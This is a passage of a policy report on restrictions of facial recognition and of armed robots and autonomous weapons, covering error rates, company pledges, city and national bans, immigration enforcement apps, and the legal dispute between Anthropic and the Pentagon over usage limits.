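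Neither country's controls would have stopped the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable hacking model that anyone can download. Moonshot published its weights less than three weeks after the Chinese draft appeared. The US Commerce Department can order an American company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall Kimi's published weights.

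## Restrictions on facial recognition

Facial recognition software cannot be recalled once it is released, so cities, legislatures and companies have mostly restricted who may use it and for what. They have done so mainly because the software sometimes misidentifies people and because, when it works, it lets the authorities identify people who are only walking down the street. Greater accuracy reduces the first problem but makes the second more serious.

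### How the software matches faces

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train it on many photographs so that two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people don't. The software scores how similar two templates are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold that the operator can set.

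The simplest use of facial recognition is one-to-one verification, in which a phone or passport gate compares a face with one stored picture. In a one-to-many search, a detective submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, and the software searches thousands or millions of photographs for the most similar faces. Live scanning runs such a search on everyone who walks past a camera, using a watchlist of people the police are looking for.

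Searching a watchlist is more likely to produce a false match than checking a face against one passport photo, because the system compares the face with everyone on the list. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a passport gate will hardly ever make one, but an innocent passer-by checked against a watchlist of 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of setting off an alert.

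Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but makes the software miss more of the people it should find. In 2019, the Axon AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board, a group of outside experts advising the largest American maker of police body cameras, explained that the right balance depends on the purpose. Police looking for a missing person with dementia might accept many false alarms. With a list of violent suspects, a false match could send an officer who expects a fight towards an innocent person.

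Suppose police scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on the watchlist, using software that detects 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will produce about 100 false alerts and 9 true ones, so about eleven in twelve alerts will be wrong despite the low false-positive rate. The other two rows below use invented figures to show what a higher threshold might do.

| Threshold | False matches | Detection | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
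|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 90% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| Higher | 0.01% | 80% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Highest | 0.001% | 60% | 1 | 6 | 86% |

Good live systems now do much better than the results in the first row. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that London's Metropolitan Police uses. At one common setting it detected 89% of the people it was looking for, and with a watchlist of 10,000 it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The force reported that 10 of its 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025 were false, after scanning about 3.1 million faces. It couldn't count the people on its watchlist whom the cameras missed.

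A deployment with a low rate of false alerts may still achieve nothing. When police in Norwich first used live scanning in November 2026, they scanned more than 7,000 people and got no matches, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026). At the example's rate of 0.1%, they would have had about seven false alerts.

### The evidence of error

The best-known early evidence was about a related technology. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Defenders of facial recognition pointed out that guessing someone's sex differs from matching two pictures of them.

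In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap for Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs affect the error rates. In one-to-many searches, African American women had the highest rates of false matches, though some of the most accurate algorithms had no measurable gap.

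Developers can fix many of these errors. About a year after *Gender Shades*, a follow-up test found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. Face matching has improved too. NIST found in 2018 that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. But those tests mostly used clear, front-facing photographs. Axon's board said that a claim of 99% accuracy means nothing until someone specifies the lighting, distance and angle, and whether the camera is moving.

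Large gaps also remain in some systems that police use. In December 2025, the British government disclosed tests of the software that forces use to search the national police database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders had earlier raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, but lowered it again after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The government has since tested a replacement, which it describes as highly accurate and free of bias, and forces can begin using it in 2027.

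The known wrongful arrests came from searches of photographs, not from live cameras. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after software matched a blurry picture from the shop to his driver's licence photograph. Before the arrest, a security contractor who had seen only the video picked his picture out of a line-up. The software selects the person in the database who looks most like the thief. A witness is likely to choose the same person, so the line-up did not independently confirm the match.

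By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after a false match. That is tiny compared with the number of searches, but it is surely an undercount, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed two more lawsuits over such arrests in 2026, one in Maryland and one in Florida.

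Police could have avoided many of these arrests without any ban. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a match followed only by a line-up. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to give a detective immunity from a lawsuit for arresting an innocent man solely because of a match, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). If other courts agree, officers will have a personal reason to look for more evidence before making an arrest.

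### What accuracy can't fix

Error-free software would not have led to Williams's arrest, but it would identify everyone at a demonstration, a clinic or a mosque. Police could always follow a suspect or ask a witness for a name. Facial recognition now lets them identify thousands of people at once, cheaply and without their knowledge, and keep the results.

Accuracy also has no effect on who is on the watchlist. Axon's board noted that most open arrest warrants in the United States are for minor offences, and that in 2013, 92% of warrants issued by the municipal court in Ferguson, Missouri, were in cases against African Americans. If police searched for everyone with a warrant, software that recognised every face equally well would still lead them to Black residents far more often. A city can reduce this problem by limiting the watchlist to people suspected of serious crimes.

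The board also worried about "mission creep", where a police force might buy the software to find missing children and later use it for something else. It therefore wanted companies to sell tools whose purpose customers could not change. It also called for laws, so that companies would not be left to regulate themselves, and for a public decision before any police force adopted the technology.

How long a restriction lasts can depend on the reason for it. A company that stops selling facial recognition because the software makes mistakes can start again when the software improves, but a restriction meant to prevent surveillance has no similar end point.

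### What companies promised, and what they did later

Google was early to limit its sales of facial recognition. In December 2018, in a post mostly about medical AI, it wrote that its cloud business would not sell "general-purpose facial recognition APIs", which let other companies' programs use the technology, until it had settled important technology and policy questions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that Google did not specify the questions or say whether it would refuse police and military customers. The restriction did not cover narrower products, and Google later gave approved media companies a tool that recognises celebrities. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms.

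In June 2019, Axon acted on its ethics board's advice about face recognition. The board had concluded that the technology was too unreliable for body cameras and worked too unevenly across races and sexes. The Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) announced that Axon had agreed to keep the technology off its products. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, used more limited wording, saying the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to Complex.

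That promise allowed research and covered only matching a face to a database. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* explains that the board distinguished this from detecting that a face is present and from following one face through a video.

In December 2025, Axon began a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore facial recognition cameras to look for some 7,000 people, 6,341 of whom the police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape. Another 724 had a warrant for a serious crime. According to the Associated Press, officers did not learn of matches while on patrol, and staff analysed the results later. The trial was to run in daylight until the end of the month. The Edmonton Police Service said that its police commission and a committee of chiefs would then consider whether to test further in 2026.

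Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. That improvement is a fair reason to test again, and hiding the matches from officers protected the public from most of the errors. But Axon did not say whose software it used, and it acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board in 2019, wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and wanted legislators to debate the technology before police tried it. Edmonton's police gave the provincial privacy commissioner their assessment on the day they announced the trial, which left no time for anyone to object. As late as July 2026, Techdirt wrote that Axon "still hasn't made a foray into facial recognition", which is true only of the products it sells. Axon's competitor Motorola says it can also add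 facial recognition but has chosen not to use it to identify people proactively.

Three larger companies announced restrictions within four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer.

- IBM told Congress that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". In 2023 it nevertheless won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric system for Britain's Home Office that would include matching faces. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance.
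- Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face-matching software, Rekognition, and extended it in 2021 until further notice. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that its moratorium covered only the matching of faces in criminal investigations.
- Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law based on human rights. Congress has not passed one. In 2024 Microsoft added a similar rule to the terms of the service through which it offers OpenAI's models.

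Of the three, Microsoft gave the clearest condition for ending its restriction. But all three promises depended on narrow terms, such as "general purpose" and "police departments", and only the companies could decide what they meant. Such a promise can stop a company from selling an ordinary product to a local police force, but not necessarily from selling a custom system to a national government.

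In November 2021 Facebook said it would stop recognising people in users' photographs and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It had recently paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects such data, so principle was probably not its only motive. Deleting the templates was harder to reverse than a promise, because Facebook would have to collect them again. But the company, now called Meta, kept the underlying technology and said it might use it for narrower purposes.

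In 2024 Meta began using facial recognition again, to catch fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to let wearers of its smart glasses identify people, with a feature it called "Name Tag" internally. Account recovery is one-to-one verification with the user's consent, but glasses that identify strangers without their consent would be much closer to the surveillance that people had feared in 2021.

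Two Harvard students showed in 2024 that leaving facial recognition out of Meta's glasses does not prevent people from using them to identify strangers. They connected a pair to PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, and identified people they met on the subway.

### Clearview AI and the gap in the market

Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built a tool for identifying people from a photograph but had decided to withhold it. Clearview AI, a small New York company, later built such a tool. It copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without permission and sold police a search engine for them, which let detectives search for people who had never been arrested or applied for a driving licence. Few people had heard of the company until The New York Times described it in January 2020, five months before the announcements by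 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft.

Police therefore still had suppliers despite those companies' restraint, which may have helped the least cautious supplier by removing competitors. Clearview still has many public customers, and Techdirt lists US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) among them. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the software months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases. *Harris County to consider AI facial recognition contract and flood mitigation funding* (Thomason, 2026) reports that commissioners in the Texas county were due to discuss a contract on 19 November.

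The missing-person cases show why police want Clearview's tool, since a missing child may not be in any government database. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype the company has built that could follow a match with automated research on the person's background, online identity and associates. A false match would then produce a detailed file on the wrong person, and a correct match would give police far more information than they need to identify a suspect.

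Courts and regulators have constrained Clearview slowly, but more than its competitors' example did. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit by the ACLU and agreed not to sell its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States. It could still sell to the police almost everywhere. People whose photographs it had copied also sued. Because the company could not afford a large payment, their lawyers negotiated a share in its future value, which would also have given its victims an interest in its growth. A federal appeals court threw out that deal in July 2026. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges wanted evidence that someone representing the nationwide group had agreed to such "meager" benefits. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, adds that they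 thought the deal was designed largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment.

Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. More than four years later, the company was still fighting the fine and the order. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argues it does not monitor people's behaviour and that having to delete the data could end its business. The second argument is a good reason to think deletion would be a more effective penalty than a fine.

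### City and state bans

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban facial recognition. The ban covered the police and other city departments, but not businesses, residents or federal officers. The ordinance cited racial injustice and a threat to people's "ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". Other places followed, and the Associated Press counts several states and dozens of cities that have tried to curtail police use of the technology.

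Some states and cities soon loosened their rules. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission. A year later, the legislature permitted software that scored at least 98% in NIST's tests. That condition treats error as the problem, and a good score on clear photographs is weak evidence that the software will work on a blurry picture from a shop. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, but in 2022, when homicides were rising, it allowed police to use it to search for suspects in violent crimes. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

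Police have also got around bans that remained in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. At least five searches were run for San Francisco police, and none found a match. In New Orleans, police received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although the 2022 rules did not allow this.

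Despite these failures, San Francisco's ban probably prevented most of the searches its officers would otherwise have made, since five requests in about five years are very few for a large police force. But a ban should cover results that police get from others as well as software they run themselves, and someone outside the force needs to check the records.

### Europe's ban and Britain's expansion

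Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a sentence of at least four years.

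Even then, the country must pass its own law allowing this. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Article 5 also bans building a face database by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its own.

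The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which the act treats as high-risk and regulates less strictly. Police can therefore film a crowd and identify people in it later, although they need approval for a search and may search only in connection with a crime. In 2025 Hungary changed its law to let police use facial recognition on people who attend banned events, including Pride marches. Whether police identify people within a second or a week makes little difference to someone deciding whether to march. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, including those on searches of recorded footage, until as late as December 2027.

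Britain, which has left the EU, is expanding its use of facial recognition rather than restricting it. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition in England and Wales. London's police have begun a trial that gives 100 officers facial recognition on their phones, so they can check a face almost anywhere.

The best evidence that the technology is useful comes from the British police. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests after live alerts in the same year that it had 10 false alerts. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 173 arrests from fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnapping. Some of those arrested might otherwise have stayed free for years, because an officer can't memorise thousands of faces.

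The Home Office also credits the cameras with a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls. But it gives no figures for a similar area without the cameras, so the falls may have had other causes. In a study with a better comparison, Johnson and colleagues (2024) followed 268 American cities over more than two decades. They linked police use of facial recognition to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, with larger effects in cities that adopted it earlier. But those cities may have improved their policing in other ways at the same time.

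A correct match does not always identify someone who should be arrested. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaking their conditions. The other 79 had apparently done nothing to justify an arrest that day. Checking on them may still be worthwhile, but police are then using the cameras to supervise people with a record rather than to find fugitives, and the list of people they check could easily grow.

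In November 2026 the British government promised a law that would allow facial recognition only when officers have reason to believe that people they are looking for could be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, and software would need independent tests for bias. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the existing oversight commissioner supports the plan but wants Parliament to spell out the safeguards. Independent testing is a good response to the objection about errors. The location condition is weaker, because police in a city of nine million can nearly always say that someone they are looking for might be nearby. Europe's requirement for approval by a court or another independent body is a better check.

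### American immigration enforcement

Federal immigration officers use facial recognition on American streets more widely than anyone else. Since 2025, ICE and Customs and Border Protection have used an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app returns personal details and any deportation order. According to Vanderbilt Law School, ICE had previously limited facial recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation. The school also cites an estimate, from a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago, that the app has been used in the field more than 100,000 times.

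The app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Searching even a small part of that collection creates far more chances of a false match than searching a British watchlist, and the officer takes the picture outdoors, often of someone who doesn't want to cooperate. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app has made mistakes and that officers have used it on American citizens. A directive of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs both agencies, forbids them to act on a match alone, but civil liberties groups have asked whether the directive still applies, according to Biometric Update.

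Local police have begun to get similar tools. A second ICE app compares faces with more than 250 million government records and displays an instruction either not to detain the person or to contact ICE for more information. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that about 1,300 police agencies take part in the programme the app appears to serve. DHS keeps every photograph for 15 years and acknowledges in its assessment of the app that some will be of citizens. The department says its methods are constitutional and that it respects civil liberties and privacy.

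Officers have also used the technology on people who watch or oppose them. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in June 2026 that the department had used it on protesters, and had recognised some people from protests in Oregon at a later one in New Jersey. Those matches may all have been correct, but accurate tracking is itself a problem, because people who know that the government can follow them from one protest to the next may stay at home. Observers of immigration raids in Maine have filed a class action over the practice, according to Biometric Update.

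Local bans do not stop federal officers from using facial recognition. Minneapolis forbade its own police to use it in 2021. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) recount in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that federal officers then used Mobile Fortify throughout a campaign there in early 2026, which led to about 4,000 arrests by the city's estimate. They argue that Black migrants bear a double burden, because officers scan them more often and the software has historically been less accurate on darker skin. Better software would reduce the errors but not the more frequent scanning.

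Illinois and Chicago argue in their lawsuit that DHS has exceeded its powers by scanning people without suspicion, according to Biometric Update. IBTimes UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions* (2026) reports that House Democrats have questioned Clearview and eleven other DHS contractors about their contracts and safeguards. But letters from a minority party can't make the department stop. When a group of senators asked ICE to give up its app in 2025, Senator Edward Markey told NPR (2025) that Americans have a right to walk through public spaces "without being surveilled", but use of the app still spread.

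Markey and four other members of Congress reintroduced a bill in September 2026 that would go much further. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reports that federal agencies would need explicit permission from Congress for any biometric surveillance system, and that states would have to pass matching bans to keep certain federal grants. Earlier versions have failed since 2020. The bill would also prevent local police from making the kind of arrests made in Croydon, unless legislators wrote exceptions like those in Europe. Its advantage is that an agency would have to persuade legislators that identifying people in public was justified at all, and could not satisfy the bill by buying more accurate software.

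## Restrictions on armed robots and autonomous weapons

People use the phrase "killer robot" for machines that raise very different problems, and a rule written for one often doesn't cover the others.

With a remotely operated armed robot, a person watches through a camera and decides when to fire. Most military drones work this way. A commercial robot with a weapon added is a machine built for another purpose, such as inspecting factories, that someone has fitted with a gun. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does this by processing data from its sensors (Human Rights Watch, 2024), and it doesn't have to look like a robot or use modern AI. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a person firing them.

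| Machine | What triggers each shot | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated armed robot | A person at a distance | The laws of war for armies, and local policies and state laws for police |
| Commercial robot with a weapon added | Usually a person at a distance | The robot makers' 2022 pledge and their terms of sale |
| Autonomous weapon | Sensors and software, after a person activates them | A Pentagon directive, some AI companies' contracts, and a treaty that countries are still discussing |

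The categories can overlap. A robot dog with a rifle on its back becomes an autonomous weapon if its owner installs software that picks the targets.

### The robot makers' pledge

On 6 October 2022, six companies published an open letter promising not to arm their robots. The best known was Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the dog-like robot Spot. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, a Chinese company whose robot dogs are much cheaper than Spot. *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* (Contreras, 2022) reports that the companies were responding to videos of people putting weapons on commercial robots, including Spot.

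The companies were worried about robots that are "widely available to the public" and can reach places where people live and work, according to Fortune (2022). Their central promise was "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" (Michigan Tech, 2022). They also promised not to weaponize their software or help others do so. They said they would review customers' plans when possible and explore technical features that could make robots harder to misuse.

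The pledge covered only "general-purpose" robots, which excludes any machine designed as a weapon from the start. The signatories also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to "defend themselves and uphold their laws", ZME Science reports. The pledge therefore did not apply to military drones or police bomb-disposal robots, and a signatory could still sell an army an unarmed robot for scouting. Nor did it depend on whether a weapon was autonomous, so it ruled out mounting a remote-controlled gun on Spot but did not cover an autonomous missile.

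The letter set no penalty and named nobody to investigate complaints. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale forbid customers to use Spot as a weapon, and the company can stop serving a customer who does. That has little effect on someone who bought the robot second-hand and can repair it. Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, seemed to recognise this when he said, in a statement quoted by The Robot Report, that "we need policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing it."

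A manufacturer may have little control over whether its robots are armed. In 2023, US Marines fired an anti-tank rocket launcher from a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree model. The following year, Chinese soldiers brought a robot dog carrying a rifle to an exercise in Cambodia, and it also resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the Chinese military, which may well be true, since an army can buy a cheap robot from a dealer.

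Some rival companies never made the pledge. Within two months of the letter, Michigan Tech added a note about a Chinese company's robot dog that carried a machine gun and could be dropped from a drone. Arms manufacturers have put guns on robots from Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells to the military. Its chief executive in 2022, Jiren Parikh, said it would not tell government customers how to use the robots, though it sold only to the United States and its allies. An army that wants an armed robot dog can therefore still get one, and the pledge mostly affects which company's robot it gets.

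The pledge may still do some good among individual buyers. A person who wants to arm a robot at home has to violate the maker's terms and perhaps get around its software, and most people won't bother. The signatories also had a commercial reason to be sincere, because warehouses will have trouble persuading staff to work beside a robot they have seen shooting at targets.

### Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

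In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover inside a college building. When hours of negotiation failed, police put about a pound of explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge. This was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. A grand jury later declined to indict the officers.

Officers made every decision that night, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected it. The harder issue is when police may kill. American police may generally use deadly force against someone who poses a serious and immediate threat, often to the officer at the scene. An officer operating a robot from another room is safe, so using one removes one of the usual justifications for killing and may also give police time to try something else. The Dallas police chief said every other option would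 have exposed officers to great danger. That is a serious argument when a man has just shot a dozen people and is threatening to shoot more, but it would be a poor one if police began using the method on an armed person alone in a house.

San Francisco tried to write a rule on armed robots before its police had any. A 2021 California law requires police to get elected officials' approval for how they use military-style equipment. When San Francisco's police submitted their policy, a member of the city's board of supervisors added a sentence forbidding them to use robots for force against anyone. The police replaced it with one that allowed a robot to kill when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other option. They said they wanted to be able to send in a robot with an explosive charge, not a gun, in an emergency such as a mass shooting.

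San Francisco's supervisors approved lethal use of police robots by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. After a week of protests, they reversed themselves, forbade lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The reversal is weaker than a permanent ban, since the committee could bring the proposal back. But it established that any future plan would need a public vote, whereas in Dallas police improvised and the public found out afterwards.

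Since 2015, North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones but allowed less lethal ones such as tear gas. In 2023, Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill to outlaw making, selling or operating armed robots. Boston Dynamics and the state's branch of the ACLU supported it. The bill exempted the military and its contractors, and let bomb squads keep using robots to destroy explosives. Unlike the robot makers' pledge, a law like this would bind people who add weapons to robots, as well as companies that never signed the pledge.

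### What AI companies agreed not to do for armies

An army may use the same AI model to summarise reports, write code or choose targets, so AI companies' restrictions have depended on how the customer uses the product.

Google adopted its restriction after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone video. In June 2018 it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The rule was narrower than many protesters wanted. Google could plausibly have kept Maven without breaking the rule, because software that labels objects in a video does not directly injure anyone, but it chose to let the contract lapse.

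Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. Google replaced its list of forbidden uses with promises of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. It could still refuse a contract because of these promises, but employees and customers can't tell from them beforehand which contracts it would refuse.

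In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow work such as helping a Pentagon research agency secure open-source software. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, an arms company, on defending American forces against drones. The old policy was crude, since it would have kept a military hospital from using ChatGPT for paperwork, but anyone could tell whether a customer was an army. Under the new policy, OpenAI has to judge whether a drone defence system counts as a weapon.

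### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The policy that applied to this work permitted offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these terms and gives a detailed history of the dispute.

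In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. As with facial recognition, improving the models could resolve the concern about reliability but not the one about surveillance.

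On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with it.

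The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having any say. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more practically that an army can't plan around an essential tool if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic's side can answer that an army can plan around a limit written into a contract. Amodei had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

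Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and by late September it had won one case and lost the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had originally argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door, but by the time of the ruling it no longer disputed that the company lacked such access once the model was running on a national security system. Judge Lin also noted that the department kept negotiating after it announced the ban, and that an official wrote "we are very close here." She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier, but found that it could not brand a critic as a saboteur under the law before her.

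The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, which defines the risk more broadly. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the reasoning. The majority read the law to cover the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function. It held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic might have no way to switch Claude off, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

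Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean something deceptive, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress did not have in mind a company that openly enforces limits in its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority was right that new versions matter, because training can change a model's behaviour without the customer knowing why. But that is true of every AI supplier, so if the definition requires no bad motive, it would seem to cover any of them that said no to the Pentagon.

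On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands until then, and is separate from the export controls that the Commerce Department put on two of Anthropic's models in June.

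Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, but probably not other AI. Anthropic also lost a customer over uses that the customer said it wasn't planning.

### The Pentagon's own rule

The American military adopted Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive permits these weapons, although people sometimes describe it as a ban. It requires them to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer might approve each shot, or only choose the area and the hour in which a weapon can search for tanks.

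Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts some kinds, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Anthropic's contract was stricter, because it would have kept Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare even after a weapon had passed every review. It was also harder for the Pentagon to change on its own. The directive is department policy, so a secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The department only has to report the change to Congress within 30 days. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" doesn't protect against such a change, since a use can be lawful even if it violates the department's current policy.

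### Votes in New York and a veto in Geneva

Most governments say they want international rules on autonomous weapons. The United Nations General Assembly has passed resolutions on these weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show which states are willing to support such rules. Each resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and gives every member state a vote.

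| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

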